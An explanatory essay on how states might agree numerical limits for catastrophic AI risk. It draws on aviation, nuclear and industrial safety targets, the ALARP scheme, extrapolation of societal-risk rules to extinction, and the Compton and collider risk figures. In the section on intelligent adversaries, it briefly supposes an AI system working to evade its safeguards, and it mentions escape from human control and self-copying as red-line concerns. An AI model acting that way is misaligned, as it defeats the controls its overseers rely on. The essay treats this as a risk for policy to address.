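# Agreeing on an acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk between states with different risk tolerances

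## What does it mean to set an acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk?

An acceptable level of risk is the amount of possible harm that a regulator, a company or a society will tolerate in exchange for the benefits of an activity. Regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have set such levels in writing for decades, often as a yearly probability of death. Governments now have a similar decision to make about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, from mass casualties to human extinction.

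Suppose several states agree to let advanced AI systems go ahead once a certifier has found them safe, and a developer in one state asks to train or release a new system. If the certifier approves, the developer's home state stands to collect much of the tax revenue and perhaps gain a military advantage. But an engineered epidemic, or a system that escapes human control, would not stop at that state's border, so people everywhere bear some of the risk, and most of them live in states with no authority over the developer.

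No amount of testing brings the risk to zero. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the absence of any "nil risk" among the things that everybody already knows. The certifier's approval therefore means that somebody has judged the remaining risk small enough. The agreement can state how small that risk must be or leave the certifier to decide case by case.

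### Risk, thresholds and red lines

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that frontier AI is safe, applies that definition to AI. In everyday speech, "risk" often means only one of the two. A company releasing a model might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious person acquires a biological weapon. To know the risk, a regulator would also need an estimate of how many people such a weapon would kill.

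The bioweapon example comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which distinguishes several kinds of limit that people easily confuse. The paper defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, in terms of both likelihood and severity. For example, a threshold could state that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

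A capability threshold is an ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to add safeguards before going on. Most of the limits that AI companies have published are capability thresholds, including those that followed their pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. OpenAI places a model at its "High" level for cyber risk if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model can cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, which depends on the harm that would follow rather than on what the model can do.

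A compute threshold is cruder. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train it. Anyone with the training records can check that figure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is a weak indicator of danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

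A red line rules out an ability or behaviour regardless of the safeguards. For example, states might forbid any system that can copy itself to outside computers against its operator's wishes. Older safety law contains a few outright bans of this sort. Britain prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because, according to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), nobody could find a control measure that they trusted to work. Some AI developers use something close to a red line. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes these limits as tripwires, which are capability thresholds whose stated consequence is "do not release" or "stop development".

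### How a risk threshold reaches a decision

A certifier can apply a risk threshold directly by estimating a system's risk and checking whether it exceeds the threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and the certifier estimates the risk again. Koessler and colleagues found this to be the usual practice in other industries. Instead of being refused, a developer whose system exceeds the threshold can also be required to notify a regulator who holds a veto, or to run deeper tests.

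Regulators can also use a risk threshold indirectly, to set a capability threshold. They first decide how much risk is tolerable, then build a risk model that maps the pathways from what a system can do to the harm people suffer. They use the model to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the certifier then tests only for capability.

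Anterola and colleagues estimate how much harm AI adds through cyberattacks. For each pathway of attack, they calculate the expected harm per year as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by a success. They do this with and without AI, then add up the differences over all pathways. In a hypothetical example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, so the expected harm without AI is $100 million a year. If the regulator limits added harm to $40 million a year, the success rate can rise to 2.8%, as long as the number of attempts and the cost of each success stay the same. The regulator then looks for the test score at which a model would raise the success rate to 2.8%, and writes that score into the rule as the capability threshold.

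The paper's model also includes a factor for how a system is released. The factor equals 1 for a public interface, less than 1 when access is restricted to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can download and alter. A certificate would therefore have to cover a system together with the way its developer releases it. The model's weakness is its parameter values, because the paper offers its values for cyber only as illustrations and finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

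Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly indirectly, and they want the threshold to inform the decision without settling it in both direct and indirect use. This is reasonable advice for a company, but it creates a problem for an agreement between states, because a capability threshold implies a judgement about tolerable risk even if nobody has stated one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this criticism of the Google DeepMind wording quoted above. It treats each capability threshold as an implicit risk tolerance, finds the terms vague, and calls for a maximum risk expressed as probability and severity. Two states could sign the same capability threshold while holding very different views of the risk it allows, and might notice only when a hard case came up.

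### The choices inside a limit

A risk threshold looks like a single number, but the number has no definite meaning until its authors have made several further choices.

States setting an acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk must decide which harms count. According to Anterola and colleagues, the frontier AI laws of California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Human extinction is about eight orders of magnitude worse than the 50-person threshold. States must also decide whether to set one limit for all pathways to harm or a separate limit for each. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined, which kept the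 total allowed risk roughly the same. States must also decide which harms to attribute to an AI system. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might include harm that criminals do with a system and exclude harm to workers whom the system displaces.

A limit must also specify the period and territory it covers. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per reactor-year. A twelve-month period would suit the business cycle of AI companies, but it would miss the harm from a group that took several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help. The US nuclear regulator counts people within one mile of a plant when it assesses individual risk, and within 50 miles when it assesses risk to society. AI companies serve customers worldwide, so their limit may need no geographic boundary. A national certifier that counted only domestic harm could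 approve a system that mostly endangered people abroad.

A limit can also apply either to total risk or to marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to some baseline. Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure marginal risk, provided that it is expressed as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers differ in whether they compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline rises with every release, total risk can grow without any single assessment showing it.

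A limit may apply to each system or to all systems together, and to a single year or a longer period. For example, the parties might agree to "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills a million people". If they mean one system in one year, and 50 certified systems run exactly at the limit with independent risks, the chance of at least one such event is about 1 in 200 in a year and about 1 in 20 over a decade. If they mean all systems together over the whole decade, each of the 50 may contribute only about 1 in 5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter. And if certifiers compare each new generation of systems only with the last, twenty generations could each be validly certified while adding 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, for a total increase of 1 in 500.

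### Individual risk, societal risk and the two-limit scheme

Regulators commonly set one limit for individual risk, the yearly chance that one exposed person dies, and another for societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people. HSE's limit for individual risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. Its limit for societal risk is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people.

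A cap on individual risk does very little on its own to limit the risk of catastrophe. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth exposes each person to a yearly risk of one in a million, which HSE considers very low for an individual. The expected toll is still about 8,000 deaths a year, and the actual outcome would be either no deaths or the end of humanity. HSE acknowledged that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", and warned that its 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations.

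HSE uses two boundaries to classify risk. Above the upper one, risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the operator must reduce it or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. Below the lower one, which for an individual is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, risk is broadly acceptable and the regulator seldom asks for further reductions. Risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who accept a risk take it pretty well as it stands, whereas people who tolerate one put up with it for some benefit and expect it to be reduced further where possible.

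The upper boundary is based on the principle of equity that every person has a right to a certain level of protection, which benefits to other people cannot override. In the middle band, decisions depend mainly on comparing costs and benefits, so two states can apply the same rule and reach different results. A state that values preventing one death at £1 million, HSE's benchmark in 2001, will tend to demand fewer safeguards than a state that uses a higher figure. Benefits also affect where the upper boundary is set. Koessler and colleagues point out that regulators may ignore benefits when they apply a limit but should consider them when they set it, so states that expect much from AI have a reason to argue for a looser limit. The same paper reports complaints that ALARP is vague and stifles innovation. HSE (2025) was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change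 the scheme's principles.

Neither boundary has to be a number. "Only proceed if risk is deemed low" is also a threshold, although Koessler and colleagues found qualitative limits to be very uncommon in regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", or as a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. Words are easier to agree on, partly because each party can interpret them differently. One certifier may take "unlikely" to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. Numbers leave less room for interpretation, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that a score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. HSE asked readers to treat even its own figures as guidelines.

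### Beliefs, values and stakes

Two certifiers can read the same file, apply the same limit and still disagree about whether to release a system. HSE described the sources of such disagreements when discussing reactors and other large industrial hazards. Some people doubt what experts tell them, and some object on ethical grounds to particular activities or forms of harm. The risks and benefits may also fall on different people, as when a dam endangers people living below it but supplies others further away. The corresponding differences between states are in their beliefs, values and stakes.

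Beliefs are about factual questions, such as how likely a system is to cause a catastrophe, how bad that catastrophe would be, and how well the safeguards work. Values determine how much each outcome matters to a state. They include how much it would pay to reduce risk to life, how much weight it gives future generations, and how cautious it is when the evidence is poor. A state will set a looser limit if it worries most about forgone benefits, and a stricter one, to leave a margin of safety, if it worries most about missing a danger. Stakes are what a state itself would gain if things went well and lose if they went badly.

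States may vote differently on an AI risk because they expect different benefits, estimate the risk differently, or hold different values, and the votes don't show which. For example, two states might care equally about human life and both put the chance of catastrophe from a new system at 1 in 1,000. One hosts the developer and votes yes because it expects faster growth and a stronger army. The other expects few of the benefits and votes no. A share in the revenue might change the second state's vote, but joint testing would not, because the states already agree on the risk. The votes would be the same if the states had identical stakes but one put the chance at 1 in 100,000 and the other at 1 in 100. In that case, joint testing might bring them closer together. Neither measure would do much to resolve a disagreement about how much unborn generations count.

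The categories overlap in practice. HSE observed that one society may tolerate what another finds unacceptable, and that tolerance may differ between peace and war. War changes a country's stakes at least as much as its values. Stakes can also influence beliefs. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk when a limit would otherwise block a release. A government whose economy or army depends on that release has much the same incentive.

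## Where do nuclear and aviation safety targets come from, and do they carry over to AI?

People who want numerical limits on catastrophic AI risk often start from the limits regulators already apply to airliners and nuclear reactors. A frequently cited figure is one in a billion per flight hour, the highest probability regulators accept for a failure that would bring down an airliner. How useful this figure is for AI depends on where it came from.

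### The aviation figure

The aviation target goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. According to an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, British officials put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million hours of flight. They estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems rather than causes such as weather or pilot error. They concluded that system faults on the new aircraft should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours of flight.

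The officials then had to turn this total into something that an engineer could check. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft would have been, in the FAA's words, "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". They assumed instead that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning faults or combinations of faults that would stop it from flying on and landing safely. They gave each condition an equal share of the total:

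1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The 100 conditions were an assumption that nobody had checked by counting. *System Design and Analysis*, the parallel guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), acknowledges that the number is arbitrary. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, every one would pass, but the aircraft's total risk would be five times the target.

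Sources also disagree about the historical accident rate behind the target. The JAA's account puts it at one system-related accident per 10 million flight hours, so the target held new designs to the existing standard. The International Federation of Airworthiness, a body that promotes air safety, gives a rate of four per 10 million, which would mean that regulators demanded a fourfold improvement. The federation points out that a 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours. At one accident per million hours, a person who spent that whole life in the air would have slightly less than one accident on average.

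Regulators use the figure more narrowly than people who quote it tend to suggest. The FAA applies it only to "statistically controllable" hazards and says it is not a goal or an expectation for the accident rate. A design can meet the figure and still be inadequate if experience shows the failure does occur. Designers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

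Aviation regulators do not assign probabilities to some hazards. The FAA cannot determine probabilities for evacuation equipment because so many factors can lead to an emergency evacuation, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors. The JAA made a similar exception for software, reasoning that nobody can assess the number or kinds of errors that remain after testing, and referred manufacturers to separate software standards.

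The FAA has kept the values from the Concorde programme because aircraft designed under both those values and the rules on backups and engineering judgement have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is a better reason to trust the values than the arithmetic originally used to derive them.

### The nuclear goals

Early nuclear regulators had no numerical safety target. They made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required containment and isolation to protect the public, but they never quantified the remaining risk. This account comes from *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh for an advisory office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

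In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit that tied the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine released. In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents, defined by radiation dose, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed the same one-in-a-million figure but applied it to a different harm, an accident with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash.

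After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the committee drew up a fuller set of trial goals. It compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, a little over a year's output from a large reactor. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. It set the limits on early deaths at one-fifth of those levels.

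The committee also proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel. Sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures would make it hard to show with great confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than that. The committee therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a meltdown would lead to a large release of radioactivity outside the plant, so that there would be a second line of protection if meltdowns turned out to be more likely than estimated.

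In 1986, the NRC set its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of fatal cancer from other causes. If roughly 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year and 1 in 500 dies of cancer, the limits are about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

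Because these goals concern people outside the plant, regulators also use intermediate limits on what happens inside it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of safety rules in four industries, give the American limits as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core and 1 in a million for a large release. The connection to the goals is a chain of probabilities:

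yearly risk to a neighbour = chance of core damage × chance that core damage leads to a large release × chance that the release kills the neighbour

If a plant runs exactly at both limits, 1 in 100 cases of core damage leads to a large release. The plant would still meet the goal of 1 in 2 million if such a release gave the average neighbour up to a 1 in 2 chance of prompt death. The limits are therefore consistent with the goals, although the calculation depends on the wind, the speed of evacuation and the number of deaths from smaller releases. The NRC (1998) describes the metrics its staff use to screen safety issues as derived from the goals, but both numbers were in circulation before the goals existed.

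The 1986 policy statement was not a regulation, according to the NRC, although Behrens and Özcan present the limits as requirements on operators. The statement did influence later decisions, chiefly about whether to require improvements at existing plants. Chilk (1990), the Commission's secretary, recalls in the memorandum *SECY-89-102* that the Commission believed stating a level of safety "considered to be safe enough" would improve public understanding and confidence.

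Britain's regulators apply the same two risk thresholds to nuclear plants that HSE uses elsewhere. For a member of the public, these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. According to Koessler and colleagues, HSE looked at the risks people accept in common activities such as driving, so the British figures, like the American ones, were set by reference to everyday risks.

The American goal for prompt death is about 200 times stricter than the British ceiling, but only twice as strict as the lower British boundary. The second comparison is fairer because the ALARP duty still applies below the ceiling. A treaty that used the American 0.1% rule would permit three times as much nuclear risk in a country where people die in accidents three times as often as Americans do.

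### Differences between countries and industries

Regulators set acceptable risk levels in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. They study the risks that people already accept, copy another industry or country, or weigh costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied, which may explain why so many of them limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the number is right than if each regulator had reached it independently.

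Limits on accidents that kill many people at once differ much more. In a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000 (cited in Koessler et al.).

The two ends of the range correspond to British and Swiss limits. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment treats 1 in a billion as unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion as acceptable. The risk that the British regulator found acceptable is 1,000 times the level that the Swiss one treats as unacceptable.

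Some of this difference may come from what the limits cover. If the British figure applied to a national transport network and the Swiss figure to a single site, the two countries' attitudes to risk could be closer than the figures suggest. But scope alone would hardly explain the whole difference, because Switzerland would need 100,000 sites running at the limit for the totals to match.

Countries also regulate risk differently within a single industry. Behrens and Özcan report that France has a stricter limit on core damage than the United States. The French limit is apparently 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, though their text is missing the minus sign in the exponent. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numerical limits and judges plant by plant whether the operator has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). International nuclear standards leave such choices to national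 authorities.

### Extending a rule to extinction

Rules on large accidents become stricter as the death toll rises, but at different rates. The Dutch rule for nuclear plants is steep. For every tenfold increase in deaths, the maximum allowed yearly probability falls by a factor of 100. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100, and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

For 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, N is 800 million and N² is 6.4 × 10¹⁷. The rule gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, or one extinction in 64 billion trillion years. Dividing by N instead of N² would make the limit 800 million times looser, at 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or one extinction in 80 trillion years.

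The exponent reflects how averse a regulator is to large accidents. Dividing by N keeps the expected number of deaths constant, so a death counts the same whether it happens alone or along with thousands of others. Dividing by N² adds a strong aversion to large accidents. According to the NRC history, the American advisory committee took a position between the two in 1980, proposing a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Used as an exponent, this makes 1,000 deaths in one accident count for about as much as 4,000 deaths in separate accidents.

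The rule's starting point also matters. The table extends the Dutch rule and HSE's societal limit for major industrial sites to 8 billion deaths. N is the death toll divided by the toll at which each rule starts.

| Limit divided by | From the Dutch starting point (10 deaths, 1 in 100,000) | From HSE's starting point (50 deaths, 1 in 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year |
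| N^1.2 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year |
| N² | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ a year |

At 8 billion deaths, replacing the Dutch starting point with HSE's changes the limit by a factor of between 100 and 500, while replacing N with N² changes it by a factor of at least 160 million. Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, which is closer to the range regulators had in mind, the same choice of exponent changes the limit by a factor of only 100. People can use evidence from real accidents to argue about that difference, but they have no comparable experience to draw on for 8 billion deaths.

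Limits on individual risk also give very different answers. Applied to an event that kills everyone, the American goal for prompt death would permit a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction each year, and the British ceiling would permit 1 in 10,000. Negotiators could therefore use nuclear safety precedents to defend almost any limit on extinction risk between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻²³ a year, depending on which precedent they chose.

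The formulas also don't account for what makes extinction different from other disasters. Under the Dutch rule, the limit for an event that killed 99% of humanity would be only about 2% looser than the limit for one that killed everyone. Yet some 80 million people would survive the first event and could rebuild, while extinction would mean no later generations. States that give weight to future people would want a much larger difference between the two limits, and the nuclear rules do not help them decide how large.

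No developer could show that a system meets a limit of 10⁻²³, so the limit would not work as a risk threshold. In practice, it would ban every system for which anyone could describe a plausible path to extinction. States that wanted such a ban could agree on it more openly as a red line.

### How well the analogy holds

Behrens and Özcan think regulators can learn from several sectors that partly resemble AI, though they accept that none shares all its key features. They also point out that safety rules have often arrived late. The United States, for example, introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed. Borrowing from other industries might let governments act on AI before a comparable disaster.

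At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened a meeting where experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI sectors discussed how AI compares with the other two fields. The OECD's account of the meeting reports the main objections to the comparison. Frontier AI systems are new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and the systems are general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

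The history supports this reply up to a point. Farmer proposed his criterion eight years before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. According to the NRC history, that study gave regulators their first method for quantifying the safety of the common type of American reactor. Regulators can therefore usefully discuss a limit before they can measure risk against it. But the NRC took another 11 years to adopt its final goals, and even those were not binding. In the meantime, nuclear safety rested mainly on containment, isolation and conservative design, which could protect the public even if nobody knew the probability of an accident. The nuclear precedent therefore supports starting to discuss numerical limits for AI now, but not relying on them soon.

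#### Failure data and repeated trials

Repeating the Concorde derivation for AI would run into trouble at the first step, which requires an observed rate of catastrophes. AI has no accident record that shows how often mass-casualty events occur, let alone extinction. The second step, calculating the share of accidents due to each cause, requires the same missing record.

The third step requires a list of the ways the system could fail catastrophically. Engineers can go through each of an airliner's functions and ask what would happen if it were lost, but a general-purpose AI system has no comparable list of functions. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly because a frontier system's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Assuming a total of 100 failure conditions would be even more arbitrary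 for such a system than it was for Concorde.

States could still borrow the method of dividing a total risk limit among separate hazards. They might agree on a limit, allocate parts of it to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and hold back a reserve for dangers that nobody has identified. They would have to base the limit on something other than an accident record.

Aviation regulators can also learn from repetition, because flight hours are much alike and a large fleet accumulates millions of them. When a manufacturer introduces a novel system without adequate data, the FAA allows it to build extra caution into the analysis and relax it later as service data come in. An AI regulator could take the same approach to frequent and limited harms, such as fraud. It would learn less about rare harms, because developers may replace a model before it has a long record, and the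 successor may behave differently.

Aviation's treatment of software may be the closest precedent for AI. The JAA did not ask manufacturers to show that flight software had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, because it saw no feasible way to assess the errors remaining in the software. A large AI model is harder to analyse than the software of that period, whose designers at least specified what each part was supposed to do.

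#### The size of the loss

Aviation targets allow for repeated accidents. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year and system faults cause one crash per 10 million hours, the fleet loses five aircraft a year. Each crash kills at most several hundred people, and investigators can use what they learn to make the remaining aircraft safer. That correction would be impossible after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

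Nuclear accidents can do much wider damage, and the American goals covered only part of it. In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of resources such as farmland or an important aquifer, but proposed no goal for it. In 1998, after Chernobyl, the NRC acknowledged that environmental damage could be one of a severe accident's major impacts on society.

This difference matters less at the lower end of catastrophic risk. Existing societal limits already cover death tolls of 50 or even 1,000, so states could adapt them to AI-assisted attacks of that size without extrapolating by a factor of millions. They would still have to choose between figures as far apart as the British and the Swiss ones.

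#### The consent of the people exposed

Airline passengers choose to fly, and they get much of the benefit. People who live near an industrial site often have less choice, and regulators sometimes give extra protection to those least able to leave. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. They also list the consent of those affected as a criterion that can by itself make a risk acceptable.

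The people exposed to a catastrophic AI risk resemble people living near a reactor more than airline passengers, and they include citizens of states that never joined the agreement. Nuclear regulators could at least identify and consult the people near a plant. No government can consent on behalf of another country's population, so the approval of a developer's home state would not by itself make a risk limit legitimate abroad.

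#### Intelligent adversaries

The one-in-a-billion figure covers faults, weather and similar hazards, but not sabotage, which the JAA's guidance excludes from the external events it considers. Deliberate attacks break the assumption that safeguards fail independently, which makes very small probabilities possible on paper. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts will both fail only once in a million if their failures are independent. But an attacker looks for a single method that defeats both, and can use it again once it works.

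The FAA warns that even ordinary faults may not be independent in practice, and it calls for specific studies of, for example, whether damage in one part of an aircraft could disable several systems at once. With AI, deliberate misuse is one of the main sources of catastrophic risk, and an attacker could try to defeat several safeguards together. An AI system that worked to evade its safeguards would pose the same problem without a human attacker. A certifier who multiplied the failure rates of several safeguards could therefore calculate a risk far below the actual one.

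#### The size of the benefits

When American nuclear regulators set their safety goals, they could compare reactors with coal plants, which produce the same electricity. Because the benefits were roughly equal, the regulators could concentrate on the difference in risk. AI has no substitute that would supply the same benefits with a known death toll.

Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators compared industries with different benefits. The regulators calculated how much society benefits from aviation for each death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. For AI, this method would miss benefits that never appear in a company's accounts, such as fundamental scientific advances.

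Koessler and colleagues conclude that AI regulators may have to do their own cost-benefit analysis, even though this is extremely difficult and few regulators in other industries have done it systematically. The nuclear goals reflect a judgement about how much risk is worth accepting for electricity, and states cannot infer from that judgement how much risk they should accept for AI.

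## Which limits have been proposed or adopted for AI?

Physicists have come closer to setting a limit on the chance of killing everyone than aviation and nuclear regulators, who never had to set one. During the Second World War, some physicists considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and about half a century later others considered whether a particle collider might destroy the planet. People still cite the numbers from both episodes, though both sets have serious flaws.

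### The figure attributed to Arthur Compton

By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the design of the American atomic bomb, had thought of a way the bomb might destroy the world. The heat of the explosion might make hydrogen nuclei in the sea, or nitrogen nuclei in the air, fuse. Their fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the entire ocean or atmosphere.

The best-known limit on that risk comes from Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. It became public only in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with him in *The American Weekly*. According to the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was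 slightly lower, and the work continued. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

The calculation behind Compton's figure probably never existed. The main technical analysis, by Konopinski and two colleagues, concluded that a burning patch of air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that this analysis contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and nothing from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. He had already written to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*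 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible.

Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the three-in-a-million figure, since Compton never corrected Buck's account. If so, the figure is worthless as an estimate of the risk but shows how much risk Compton was willing to accept in wartime. But in the same conversation, Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which suggests he would accept no risk at all. He gave no reason for choosing three in a million over three in a thousand or three in a billion.

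The number has also changed in retelling. An addendum to Horgan's interview with Bethe, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, puts it at one in three million, about a ninth of what Buck reported. A recent AI paper puts it at 3 in 100,000, ten times what she reported. People who cite "Compton's limit" may therefore mean figures that differ by a factor of 90.

The episode is mostly a warning for states trying to reach an agreement. One official in one country apparently chose the limit, during a war his side feared losing. Nobody consulted people in neutral countries, who would have burned with everyone else if the catastrophe had happened.

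### The collider safety reports

Around 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people worried that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of exotic matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. This could happen only if several conditions all held, and physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first few convincing.

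Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that did not depend wholly on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years. If such collisions made killer strangelets at all easily, the Moon would not have survived for 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would see far more exploding stars. From the Moon's survival, Busza and colleagues calculated upper limits on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life. These ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae and got a main figure of 1 in 50 million.

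These are upper bounds, so the true risk could be zero. Kent objected to what the physicists concluded from them. He multiplied each bound by the 6 billion people then alive. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone gives 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. He thought it obvious that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. If so, the bound alone could not show that the experiment was safe enough, although the theoretical arguments might.

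Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, reportedly considered it "absurd" to multiply a bound on the risk by the world's population, as Kent had done. Kent's answer relies on risk aversion. If losing N lives at once is at least N times as bad as losing one, and people do not prefer a gamble to its average result, then the small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing 120.

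The physicists also made more obvious mistakes. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But the bound allowed a risk of up to 1 in 50 million for each ten-year run, so over 50 million such runs it would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised them, they removed such remarks and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the American government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original paper. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get it authorised again.

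#### Kent's own limit

Kent looked for a stricter standard in British rules on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year, for events that would typically kill about five people. Five deaths at that probability amount to five millionths of an expected death a year. An event that kills 6 billion people would cause the same expected harm at a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent argued that the acceptable risk should be well below that.

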